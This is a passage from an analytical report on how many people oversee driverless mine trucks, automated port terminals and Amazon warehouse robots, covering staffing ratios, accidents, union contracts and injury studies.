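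Chinese driverless trucks are also often smaller. Those at South Pit, a large coal mine, typically carry 70 to 90 tonnes, according to InvestMETS's *EACON brings speed, precision and capability to auto-mining market*. Pitts (2026) reported that Komatsu's 1,000th truck of the largest class, commissioned in Nevada in April 2026, carries 290 tonnes. A mine needs three or four of the smaller trucks to move the same load, so it has more machines to oversee.

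### Taking the last person out of the cab

During trials, a safety driver often rides in the cab, ready to take over. The Chinese supplier EACON arrived at South Pit in November 2020 and removed the safety driver in 2022. It had 39 driverless vehicles there by the end of that year and later had 200. By its own count, EACON had automated more than 2,500 trucks by July 2026.

EACON moved faster in Western Australia. In May 2026 it began commissioning six converted Komatsu trucks at a gold mine in the Kalgoorlie region. By mid-June they were working day shifts without safety drivers while the mine's staff prepared for night shifts, according to International Mining's *EACON AHS equipped HD1500 fleet begins day shift ops in WA* (2026). By then EACON had gained several more years of experience, but the mine's staff had not. Starting in daylight is a sensible precaution, because the water-cart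 collision of 2014 and the lighting-tower near miss of 2019 both happened on night shifts.

A safety driver oversees one truck and can feel the road and reach the brake. Removing the driver is reasonable once they almost never have to take over. The relevant figure is how often safety drivers had to take over in the weeks before they were removed.

In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia put into service 100 electric trucks that have no cab. Liu Qiang, who manages their maintenance, told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that this design removes the danger of driving. The design also rules out a repeat of the December 2019 near miss, in which two trucks moved off as workers went to board them. But a field worker can no longer climb in and drive a stopped truck away. Someone has to tow it or move it by remote control. Remote control needs a working network, and a network failure may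 be why the truck stopped.

### What a Chinese draft standard asks of people

CAPID's *Requirements for safe operation of unmanned open-pit coal mines* (2026) describes the human work at these mines in some detail. It is a draft industry standard, not a law, and a Chinese industry association released it for comment in March.

The Chinese draft divides the work among dispatchers, maintenance staff and site staff. Dispatchers watch the trucks, assign their loads, respond to faults and take remote control of trucks in trouble. They also keep a log, report daily figures and arrange battery charging. Australian controllers picked up duties like these one at a time, whereas the draft makes them part of the job from the start.

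If a truck develops a serious fault, such as a large positioning error, driverless operation in that area must stop and the dispatcher must take over immediately. Before driving the truck to a safe place, the dispatcher checks the surroundings by video, sounds the horn and holds back any vehicle in the way. Remote driving is forbidden where the network signal is too weak. This could keep one person fully occupied, and a second truck might fail at the same time. Yet the draft sets no limit on the number of trucks per dispatcher, and it lets each mine set its own deadlines for reporting faults.

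Several clauses would help with problems that mines in Western Australia had already met:

- When rocks or damage block a road, the system locks it. A site worker has to confirm the repair before an authorised person can reopen it, so somebody has actually looked at the road.
- Water carts should record where they start and stop spraying and send this to the control system. A dispatcher would then know which stretches are wet without waiting for a field worker's report.
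- Driverless trucks may not exceed 40 km/h. Trucks at the Western Australian mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied drove at up to 60, and braking distance at 40 is less than half as long.

The rule for people on foot is less reassuring. If someone without authorisation enters the safety zone around a truck, the truck must brake hard. For a maintenance or site worker wearing an electronic tag, it only slows down, then returns to normal once the worker is clear. This avoids needless stops, but these workers are the most likely to be near a truck, and a tag cannot show whether they know the truck is about to move. The draft separately forbids boarding or repairing a truck in driverless mode.

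Mining companies and technology suppliers wrote most of the draft, with help from a university laboratory. According to CAPID's *《露天煤矿无人驾驶安全运营要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), the accompanying notes, they debated where to set limits on mixing people with driverless vehicles and when bad weather should stop work. They agreed in principle, but the draft still leaves gaps. For example, mines must stop work when fog or dust keeps visibility below the required level, but the draft doesn't give a distance. It also calls for separate roads for crewed and driverless trucks, while EACON, which helped write it, promotes its system as able to run them together, Zhang reported.

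It is also unclear who would employ the dispatcher. CAPID intends the standard for the mine, its contractor and the driverless-truck company, and assigns duties to job roles rather than to any of the three. A dispatcher who works for the truck company may hesitate to stop a customer's production, even with formal authority to do so.

Chinese government policy strongly favours automation. *中华人民共和国矿山安全法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft revision of China's mine safety law, would require mining companies to advance automation. China Energy News cites guidance from seven government bodies that calls for robots to replace at least 30% of dangerous and strenuous coal-mining jobs by 2026. In *关于进一步加强煤矿智能化建设和推进智能化煤矿常态化运行的通知*, a draft notice on automated coal mines in general, Xinjiang's Emergency Management Department warned that key systems were still immature and told companies not to build showpieces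 to pass inspections. Counting the jobs a mine has replaced is much easier for an inspector than judging whether enough people remain to oversee the machines.

### How many trucks each person oversees

Yang and China Energy News both report on the efficiency of driverless trucks at named Chinese mines, but neither reports how many people oversee them. In July 2025, the largest fleet at one site was 420 trucks, at the Baishihu coal mine. At 25 trucks per controller, the estimate from Western Australia, the mine would need 17 controllers on duty at once. It could manage with far fewer if the trucks rarely needed help. In the earlier example, each of 25 trucks needed three minutes of help every two hours. A controller with 100 trucks would be equally busy if each needed three minutes of help every eight hours.

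Production figures hint at how long the trucks stand still. China Energy News reports that driverless electric trucks at Tianchi Energy's Jiang'er mine cut the time per trip by 35% and reached 107% of the efficiency of crewed trucks. If both figures compare the same trucks and loads, the shorter trip time alone would have allowed 54% more trips, so most of the potential gain was lost. The trucks may have been charging, queuing at the excavator or waiting for a person. Logs of their stops would show the cause.

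A driverless mine can save little money by cutting controllers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Unmanned driving system under 5G network conditions at Bayan Obo Iron Mine* that the mine generally had three or four drivers for each truck before automation. At that rate, a mine with 100 trucks would employ 300 to 400 drivers. Staffing a control room around the clock would take about 40 people with one controller for every ten trucks, or about 16 with one for every 25. The smaller control room would save 24 jobs, compared with the hundreds already removed by automation. Huanqiu (2026) reported that Yimin expects its driverless trucks to save more than 150 million yuan a year, so the wages of a few dozen controllers would be small by comparison. A mine might still employ few controllers because it can't find or train enough people, as happened in Australia.

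Companies outside China also tend to announce how many trucks they run and how many tonnes they move. Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, said in 2023 that it would convert its entire fleet of 96 trucks, according to Safe to Work's *What are the safety values of autonomous mining vehicles?*. By November 2026 it had moved more than 500 million tonnes with 78 converted trucks, The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reported. Neither figure measures the controllers' workload. The estimate of 25 trucks per controller dates from 2020 and could be far off for a newer system or a converted fleet.

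The jobs still appear to be changing. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes companies redefining roles and retraining workers. In May 2024, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues listed reducing control-room workloads among the most important issues for automated mines.

Suppliers now want to automate more than the trucks. According to Cooper (2026), the Chinese company CiDi links driverless haulage and dispatch with excavators that people operate remotely. The excavator operator, who usually calls the trucks in to load, would then no longer be in the pit, where few other people are close enough to see a fallen rock or a muddy road. Cameras can replace part of the operator's view, but someone has to watch them. *Green, safe, efficient and low-carbon development path of open-pit coal mines* (2026), a review of Chinese coal mining, lists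 the technology for completely unmanned mines among the industry's unsolved problems.

### Accidents since 2022

Yang wrote that several Chinese open-pit coal mines with driverless trucks had no casualties in 2024, but they had also had none before introducing the trucks, so their casualty counts cannot show an improvement. Casualty counts would also have missed most of the Western Australian incidents, in which nobody was hurt. The summaries of those incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues collected end in May 2021, before most of the growth in driverless trucks.

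He Yudong, EACON's technical director, told Yang that trucks can still slide on roads left muddy by rain or spraying. Coal also reflects little laser light, which makes it harder for the sensors to filter out dust and find the edges of the mapped area.

Rio Tinto has run about 50 driverless trains since 2019, carrying iron ore from its Pilbara mines to the coast. Trains derailed in June 2022, September 2022 and June 2023, according to Safe to Work. In the June 2023 derailment, about 30 wagons overturned and damaged nearly 700 metres of track. Nobody was hurt in any of the three derailments.

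Richard Cohen, who ran Rio Tinto's railways, said the June 2023 derailment had no link to the automation and was most likely caused by a track fault. This is plausible, since track faults derail crewed trains too, but Cohen was speaking before the investigation had finished. Even if a track fault was the cause, investigators would still need to ask whether a driver could have noticed it in time, or whether the driver of an earlier train could have reported rough track. After another derailment in February 2024, Cohen said that the automated system had "worked as required", according to AMSJ's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks*. Fortescue's chief executive had said much the same about its truck collision in 2019, but a system can work as required and still lack information that a person on board would have had.

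The next accident put people in danger. Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, an automated locomotive ran into stationary wagons about 80 kilometres south of Karratha. Australia's rail safety regulator said a recovery train had reportedly hit the broken-down ore train it was sent to fetch. Five maintenance workers were at the broken-down train, and according to the Mining and Energy Union they got clear just before the impact.

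AMSJ does not report what investigators concluded, so it is unclear whether the automated system, a mechanical fault or someone's instruction was responsible. The circumstances resemble the truck recoveries of 2018 and 2019. In normal running, a driverless train has nobody aboard who could be hurt, and the control system can keep other trains well away from it. When it breaks down, people have to go out to it and a second train has to come close. The workers beside the track need to know where the second train is and who can stop it.

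## Ports under cost and labour pressure, 2016 to 2026

Driverless mines saved so much on drivers that control-room wages hardly mattered. The financial case for automating container terminals was weaker. The equipment was expensive and often slower than what it replaced, and in many countries terminal owners had to negotiate with unions over who would run it. If the wish to save money weakened oversight anywhere, it likely did so at these terminals.

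Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, counted eight fully or partly automated terminals at the time of the 2008 financial crisis and 62 by early 2022. They asked senior managers at 32 terminals why they had automated and which of the expected benefits they had achieved. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) reports a survey of more than 40 people from ports, suppliers, shipping companies and universities, most of them senior managers. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) summarised an assessment published that year by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. For its 2024 report, GAO interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions, suppliers and others.

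| Study | Cost | Productivity | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Operating expenses fell 15–35%; respondents expected 25–55% | Fell 7–15%; respondents expected a rise of 10–35% | Ports struggled most to fill specialised technical jobs |
| International Transport Forum, in Hansa | Labour cost less and equipment more; the total depended on the port | Generally no higher than at conventional terminals | Some ports shared the gains through higher pay or early retirement |
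| GAO | Recovering the investment could take 10 to 20 years or more | Interviewees disagreed | Some interviewees expected fewer jobs, others more |
| Knatz and colleagues | All terminals saved something per container; 38% had expected more | Performance became steadier | All but one terminal saved on labour |

### Lower costs, slower cranes

McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal needs operating expenses 25% below those of a conventional one to justify the extra investment. Some of the savings in its survey were above 25% and others below, and lower productivity reduces the saving per container. If a terminal's total expenses fall by 15% and it also handles 15% fewer containers, the cost per container does not change. With the most favourable figures, a 35% saving and a 7% drop in productivity, the cost per container falls by 30%.

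The managers Knatz and colleagues surveyed were more positive. But they rated each benefit on a scale up to seven, which cannot show how much money a terminal saved, and many were probably judging projects they had helped lead. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it had little reason to exaggerate the productivity loss, though it did have a reason to suggest that better planning would fix it.

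Estimates of productivity vary widely. An executive told McKinsey that ship-to-shore cranes at fully automated terminals averaged moves per hour in the low 20s, compared with the high 30s at many conventional terminals. That gap of about 40% is far larger than the one the survey found. Two operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another said that automation had doubled its terminal's capacity and helped make it the most productive in the United States.

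These accounts are compatible if people mean different things by productivity. Cranes that move fewer containers an hour can still stack them more tightly, which lets the terminal hold more. Managers in the survey by Knatz and colleagues tended to underestimate how much automation would improve their use of land.

Low productivity also has causes unrelated to supervision. The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 moves an hour from each ship-to-shore crane but at first achieved 20, because it had too few vehicles to take containers to the yard. But McKinsey reported that many ports found exceptions the greatest single obstacle to raising productivity. More than 60% of the operators it surveyed agreed that terminals with many exceptions had probably automated their manual processes without simplifying them first.

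The studies also disagree about which ports should automate. According to Hansa, the International Transport Forum concluded that terminals that mainly transfer containers between ships suit low levels of automation, because their volumes vary and they need flexibility. The Forum was concerned with the cost of machines that stand idle when volumes fall. Singapore's port officials, however, told GAO that a key reason to automate was their large share of such transfers. Another interviewee said that moving containers between ships is simpler than passing them to trucks or trains. Singapore's choice fits the history of port automation, in which terminals kept people in control of the truck handover longest. Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between a port's share of ship-to-ship transfers and automation.

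### What happened to the jobs

Automation can cut the labour needed for each ship-to-shore crane by about 50 to 60%, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy. Whether a port ends up with fewer jobs also depends on how much cargo it gains. One US operator told GAO that its automated terminal needed fewer workers for the equipment, but the extra cargo had created hundreds of jobs. Another had cut dockworkers' jobs and added skilled ones, and its labour costs rose, partly because it was handling more cargo.

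Employers and unions on the US West Coast commissioned rival studies of automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The employers' study reported that automation had doubled the speed at which terminals processed containers, according to APM Research Lab, a US public-media research group. The unions' study, by the non-profit Economic Roundtable, attributed the growth in cargo to larger terminals and to business diverted from neighbouring terminals. It also found that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, SupplyChainBrain reported.

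Five percent of 13,000 jobs is around 650. Two terminals are unlikely to have employed 13,000 people, so the total probably covers dockworkers across both ports. The share of jobs lost at the automated terminals would then be much higher than 5%. If those terminals also took cargo from neighbouring terminals, jobs may have been lost there too, and a study of the automated terminals alone would not count them.

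These figures do not show whether control rooms gained or lost staff. At APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam, oversight could come under pressure without job cuts. The automated terminal had been less productive than the company's older conventional one nearby, and the company blamed the newer terminal's small size. It planned to expand the terminal from 86 to 180 hectares and handle more containers "with the same staffing", according to a statement that Knatz and colleagues quote. If the control room also keeps the same staff, each person will oversee more machines.

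### Auckland puts drivers back

Ports of Auckland, which runs New Zealand's main import port, committed in 2016 to automating part of a working terminal. Driverless straddle carriers would run most of the yard and load the trucks. Management expected them to replace 50 to 70 of the port's 320 stevedores at first, and more by the time the project was due to finish in 2019, according to Freight News' *Voice of the workers scuppers port's automation plans*.

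In November 2020, one of the new machines went out of control and crashed into a stack. In June 2021, another hit a container because of a software problem. RNZ's *Auckland port's automation scheme scrapped, Mayor responds* (2022) reports that the port paused the project over safety. The port later resumed it, but by then the delays were disrupting the terminal just as the pandemic increased demand for imported goods. Shipping lines diverted some ships to another port and charged customers extra for the congestion.

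Roger Gray became chief executive in 2022 and ended the project within about ten weeks. He told Newstalk ZB that the software was slow, was not yet stable and needed "a number of interventions". Each intervention used some of the labour the machines were supposed to save. Two independent assessments concluded that the system needed much more time and money, but neither could determine how much.

The port first estimated the write-off at NZ$65 million, mostly for software and guidance systems. The final figure was NZ$63.1 million, and the port lost NZ$10.3 million that year, according to Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland posts loss following scrapped automation works*. The NZ Herald reported that the wider terminal project had cost NZ$330 million, but much of that had paid for a new wharf, cranes and other things the port could still use.

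Gray planned to fit 27 straddle carriers with cabs so that people could drive them. Drivers also watch for obstacles and stop when something looks wrong, so this returned oversight as well as driving to people. Nobody has published how often the driverless machines needed help, so we cannot tell how many people the port would have needed to oversee them properly.

Auckland may have been too small for the investment to pay off even if the software had worked. One GAO interviewee estimated that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year for automation to pay for itself. Auckland was handling about 13,000 a week, or 676,000 a year, when it ended the project. It also planned to have human drivers stack containers four high instead of three, which would raise the maximum capacity of a given area by a third and provide some of the capacity the port wanted without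 driverless machines.

Mark Binns, who reviewed the project independently, found that the port had signed the software contract without adequate performance guarantees and had accepted the risk that the software would not work with the port's systems. The supplier had been the port's consultant since 2012 and had helped set the assumptions behind the plan. According to the NZ Herald, the project team worked in isolation and included too few senior people who knew the port's operations well enough to test those assumptions. Managers had concerns about the project that never reached the board.

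Unions worried about safety and jobs welcomed the decision, but work at the port was also dangerous when people were in control. Four people had died in accidents linked to the port in five years, including a driver in 2018. The port has not ruled out automating later, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022).

### A contract that sets the number of operators

Auckland's managers could decide for themselves how many drivers to bring back. On the US East and Gulf coasts, employers have to negotiate staffing with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union. Fortune (2024) reported that the ILA's previous contract prevented employers from introducing semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections. The union went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation.

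Employers argued that US ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). The productivity studies give this argument little support if it is about crane speed. The argument is stronger where a port has no room to expand, because automated cranes can stack containers more densely. Some US operators told GAO that contracts requiring a minimum number of workers reduced the savings from automation.

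The union's main concern was that semi-automated cranes would replace its members. A representative of one US port union told GAO that terminals automate to shift profits from workers to operators. Unions also cite safety, and the accidents in Auckland show the risk of testing immature software in a working port. But most evidence on established terminals favours automation. One operator told GAO that injuries at its terminal fell from two or three a month to none in the months after it introduced automated yard cranes. All but one of the managers surveyed by Knatz and colleagues reported better safety. The International Transport Forum, however, found little robust data showing an overall improvement.

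USMX, the employers' group, and the ILA, the dockworkers' union, signed their *Master Contract* in March 2025, and it runs until September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, as well as remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Operators may control new yard cranes remotely, but a union member must control the container's horizontal and vertical movement when a crane serves a ship or a truck. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it must have at least one operator for each new yard crane. When it is serving only ships, the two sides negotiate the number of operators locally.

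This is very different from the practice at Long Beach on the West Coast, where operators at three desks oversaw 32 cranes. Under the ILA contract, a terminal with 32 new cranes would need at least 32 operators in busy periods. Yard cranes already in use may keep their existing staffing.

Union president Harold Daggett said the contract gave "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive. Brian Lynch, a commentator quoted by Fortune, thought it made new technology slightly easier to introduce. The contract's text partly supports both views. An employer that wants to introduce new technology must first spend up to 120 days negotiating locally. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator for a binding decision. The union can therefore delay most new technology but cannot always block it.

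The ban on full automation is also narrow, because the contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". A terminal where one person occasionally pressed a button might comply. The rule of one operator per crane protects human control better, because an employer cannot satisfy it by giving someone a nominal role.

The contract also makes these promises enforceable. The international union can request an audit of new technology by an outside auditor whom both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements workers' wages. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. By contrast, the draft Chinese standard for driverless coal mines sets no maximum number of trucks per dispatcher, so an auditor would have no limit to check against.

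### Oversight or only employment

A negotiated post can preserve oversight, or just a job that no longer contributes much to safety. Under the ILA contract, an operator who moves a container onto a truck mostly drives the crane, but also provides oversight because they watch the truck driver and can stop the crane.

The balance could change as the cranes improve. The contract encourages employers to help operators with technology such as cameras, sensors that position the load, and systems that detect obstacles. If these do nearly all the work, each operator could spend the shift watching one reliable crane. The operator would have plenty of time to handle every exception, but would also face Bainbridge's problem of staying attentive when almost nothing happens. An operator responsible for three or four cranes might stay more alert, though nobody has tested this at a port.

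Records could help show whether such posts still work as oversight if they covered how often operators stop or correct a crane, whether they do so before or after the automatic system reacts, and what happens to them when a stop was unnecessary. The contract's technology rules require training and give operators control over the load, but they do not protect an operator from a manager who objects to a stop. They also set no minimum staffing when cranes are only rearranging containers in the yard. This seems reasonable if the area is fenced and empty, but less so if mechanics are working inside.

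Before automation, gate clerks at many terminals wrote down truck and container details by hand. At some US terminals, cameras and radio tags now collect the details, and a clerk checks them on a screen. One operator told GAO that its clerks had dealt with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. If a gate handled that many in ten hours, a team of ten clerks would have 72 seconds for each truck, which is probably enough to compare a number with a photograph. If the company reduced the team to two, each clerk would have about 14 seconds. A person would still approve each truck, but the check would be much weaker unless the software sent clerks only the doubtful cases.

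A staffing minimum protects against this kind of erosion because an employer cannot quietly reduce the team. It can also keep people in jobs that better machines have made unnecessary. Under the ILA contract, that risk remains until 2030. Employers would have a better argument for changing the ratio if they published how often each crane needed help and how quickly people responded.

### When the terminal's software stops

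Extra operators are also useful when software fails. On 4 July 2023, ransomware disabled the system that container terminals at the Japanese port of Nagoya shared to plan and record container movements. Handling stopped for more than two days, until the terminals began to reopen on the afternoon of 6 July. People still drove the equipment at most of these terminals, but without the system they could not reliably tell where each container was or which truck should collect it.

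Unions have long warned that automation exposes ports to such attacks. A study they commissioned from CENIT, a transport research centre, found that fully automated terminals were highly vulnerable, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation*. Some people GAO interviewed agreed that more connected equipment creates more risk, while others thought automated systems were no more vulnerable than the internet-connected systems ports already used. Nagoya supports part of each view. An attack can stop a port that has human drivers, but a port with driverless machines has more to replace before it can work by hand.

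To fall back on manual operation, a port first needs a recent record of where its containers are, kept where an attacker on the main network cannot alter it. A storage block of the size used at Altenwerder has 1,480 positions, in stacks up to four high. Without a record, an operator could search the visible containers, but might have to move three others to reach one at the bottom of a stack. Staff would also have to write down every move, or the record would soon be wrong.

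The terminal then needs enough people who can operate the equipment. Three desks may be enough for 32 cranes in normal running, but three people can run only three cranes if each crane needs its own operator. With eight trained people, the terminal could run a quarter of its cranes and give priority to urgent cargo such as medicine. Those people need regular practice running a crane for a whole shift.

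They also need controls that work without the damaged system. A remote desk would not help if it depends on the same network, and a driver cannot sit in a straddle carrier that has no cab. Auckland had months to fit cabs after cancelling its project, but a terminal under attack would need them within hours. Staff must also be sure that the driverless machines cannot restart while people are working among them, as two trucks did at a Western Australian mine in December 2019.

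The ILA contract would help with some of these needs. A terminal with one operator per yard crane has enough people to run those cranes by hand, and ship-to-shore operators must stay on their cranes. But the contract lets operators run yard cranes remotely, so a terminal would still need a separate connection or controls on the yard cranes themselves.

### The Asian terminals

The Asian ports that US employers point to are more automated than US ports. GAO found automated yard cranes at nine of the ten foreign ports it selected, most of them in Asia, and at four of the ten largest US ports. Six of the foreign ports, but none of the US ports, had remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. In November 2025, the transport workers' federation ITF said that about 7% of container ports worldwide were highly automated and that the share was growing.

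Asian ports had reasons to automate that apply less to many US ports. The foreign ports in GAO's study handled more cargo, which spreads the cost of the equipment over more containers. Chinese terminals also lost many workers before the company could benefit from training them, according to Knatz and colleagues. Chinese managers did not consider round-the-clock operation a major reason to automate because their terminals already ran day and night. Two Chinese and two Japanese terminals rated public subsidies as important to the decision, so their investments may not have had to pay for themselves in the same way.

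Labour savings varied even within East Asia. One terminal in China saved more than it had expected, while another terminal in the region reported no saving. Knatz and colleagues promised the managers confidentiality, so their results do not show how many people oversee the machines at any one terminal.

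## Warehouse robots and the people who work with them, 2012 to 2026

Most people in a robotic warehouse take goods from shelves that robots bring to them, so the robots' speed affects how fast they have to work. They neither drive the robots nor supervise them. The best evidence comes from Amazon, partly because US Senate investigators obtained some of its internal studies. These documents show what happened when Amazon's own staff proposed slowing the work down.

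### How the shelves reach the picker

In March 2012, Amazon agreed to buy Kiva Systems for about $775 million. Amazon (2012) said Kiva's robots would improve productivity "by bringing the products directly to employees". Until then, pickers, the workers who collect the items in each order, had spent much of their time walking between shelves.

The robots carry pods, tall fabric shelving units with many small compartments. According to Amazon, software chooses each robot's route, and the robot follows barcodes on the floor to a picker's station. When one robot leaves, another often arrives immediately with the next pod. Other workers, called stowers, fill the pods in much the same way.

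This design automated carrying but not the harder task of grasping. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) points out that people still had to judge how to pick up a book or a bottle of shampoo. Amazon's later Hercules robot could carry about 567 kilograms and was only about 20 centimetres high, which left more room for stock above it. But the top compartments were about 2.4 metres from the floor, so workers needed a ladder to reach them.

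### Who may enter the robot area

Amazon kept the robots in a caged-off area, according to Fortune (2019), and pickers worked at stations along its edge. As in an automated container yard, the fence prevented most encounters between robots and people.

Some people still have to enter the area where the robots work. When Amazon had just over 100,000 robots, it described a Californian warehouse where 25 to 30 people on each shift wore a vest that sent a signal to the robots. Before walking onto the floor, each wearer activated an access path. Robots slowed down or took another route to avoid it, and stopped if they came too close.

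The vest works much like the safety boundary that a mine's control system draws around a crewed vehicle. The task is easier in a warehouse, because a robot on a flat, dry floor needs far less room to stop than a haul truck on a wet ramp. The vest can protect only someone who wears it, so the warehouse still needs the fence.

People usually go in because something has fallen out of a pod. Amazon calls this "amnesty". *Stow* (2025), a paper on an Amazon robot that fills pods, defines the term as an item falling to the floor. The paper also mentions items that stick out of a compartment and elastic bands that do not close properly, both of which can cause trouble when the pod moves.

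An employee named Thompson is an amnesty technician at the Amazon warehouse in Kent, Washington, that Stroh (2026) toured in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*. In Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*, Thompson describes the job as making sure "that these robots are always moving". A person with that aim has a reason to keep stops short, which is harmless when the obstacle is a dropped book but less so when someone needs time to find out why a robot behaved oddly.

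Amazon has since introduced robots that do not need a separate area. BTW Media contrasts Hercules, which follows a structured grid, with Proteus, which moves wheeled carts through space it shares with people. Proteus works around people who have no vest and may not be paying attention to it, so it relies much more on its own sensors.

### Many pickers and few supervisors

According to HR Grapevine (2025), a manager at one heavily automated Amazon warehouse told the New York Times that 100 of its 2,500 employees (4%) were responsible for overseeing robots. If they were split evenly over four crews, about 25 would be on duty at a time, close to the number who wore vests on each shift in California.

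The 4% may include people who mainly repair robots rather than oversee them. Amazon's head of engineering research expected that, as the company installed more complicated equipment, it would need up to three times as many maintenance technicians. A warehouse could therefore report a growing robotics team while the number of people watching the robots stayed the same.

The other workers are the large majority, and automation seems to have reduced their number per site. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited by HR Grapevine, Amazon averaged 670 workers per fulfilment centre in 2025, the fewest in 16 years. Packages handled per worker rose from about 175 in 2016 to 3,870 in 2025. This increase cannot measure how fast people work, since a typical picker at a robotic site handles 3,870 items in less than two shifts. The figure is an average across a workforce that includes many people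 who never handle packages.

*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Amazon's Eluna as an AI agent that helps operators make more informed decisions. If Eluna flags a blockage early, each operator could handle more of the floor. But operators who come to rely on its suggestions may spend less time looking at the floor themselves, which is how automation bias begins.

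### Injuries at robotic warehouses

In 2020, the investigative publication Reveal compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to Engadget, the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at the warehouses with robots. Wired reported that the records suggested robots had made work less safe by leading managers to raise performance quotas.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found a similar gap. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, the coalition reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other sites, which was therefore about 5.1. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, but Reveal had independently reached much the same result.

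Neither comparison shows that robots caused the difference, because Amazon may have put robots in its busiest warehouses or in places where it hired more inexperienced people. Comparing a warehouse with its own past is better. Reveal found that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But this is only one site, and other things may have changed there too.

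The most careful comparison is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal. It used data on more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones.

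This seems to contradict Reveal because the two used different definitions. Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, for example after a fall or a broken bone. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) explains that non-severe injuries were sprains, strains and similar problems that often led to lighter duties but not to time off. Reveal's "serious" injuries included both kinds.

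Suppose a conventional warehouse has 100 injuries, of which 23 are severe and 77 are not. Applying the two percentages gives about 14 severe and 136 non-severe injuries, for a total of 150, which matches Reveal's 50% increase. If the original injuries were evenly split, the total would rise by only 18 or 19%, and if fewer than about a third were non-severe, it would fall. So both results can be right, and whether robots made a warehouse safer depends on how many non-severe injuries one would accept to prevent a severe one.

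Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to the faster pace of work. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting than at older warehouses, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items an hour, and some said they would "zone out". Bainbridge wrote about operators with too little to do, but constant repetition can evidently dull attention too.

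Amazon says the comparison had reversed by 2022, when its robotic sites had lower rates of both total injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites. This does not contradict the earlier studies, whose data end in 2020. But Amazon's simple averages have the same weakness as Reveal's comparison, because the two groups of warehouses may differ in ways unrelated to robots.

### Project Soteria

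In December 2024, the Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report by its majority staff, who worked for its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The report draws on 135 interviews with workers and 285 documents from Amazon. Its most important evidence is two internal studies.

Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen by 40% early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of work by about 423,000 employees and tested 42 possible factors. Injury risk rose with the number of orders, the number of items a person handled per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for being slow.

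In March 2020, because of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring how fast people worked, paused automatic warnings for the slowest workers, and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team concluded that these changes had helped reduce injuries. It recommended keeping the pause on warnings and testing more flexible time off.

Amazon's leaders rejected both proposals. According to an internal report from August 2020, they wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The committee concludes that leaders refused because slower work might hurt the business.

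The team then calculated that pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 items an hour to 341 with no additional injuries, but only if Amazon made seven other changes. These included full staffing, more than six times as much additional unpaid time off, and many more written warnings, although the same report had linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

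In 2021, the team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on other tasks, and injuries to muscles and joints fell by 50%. Their average speed dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end had risen above its starting level. These are initial results from one site, so the 50% could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that a warehouse can reduce strain without reducing output. Amazon says it has introduced some form of job rotation, but did not tell the committee whether it was the one the team had tested.

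The Soteria team's most direct proposal was more use of "pod gapping", in which the robots would leave 10 to 15 seconds before the next pod arrived at a station. How much this would slow a picker depends on how many items they take from each pod. At 266 items an hour, a picker spends about 13.5 seconds on each. With three items per pod, a ten-second gap would reduce the rate to about 213 an hour. With one item per pod, it would fall to about 153, and a manager would have good reason to worry about late orders.

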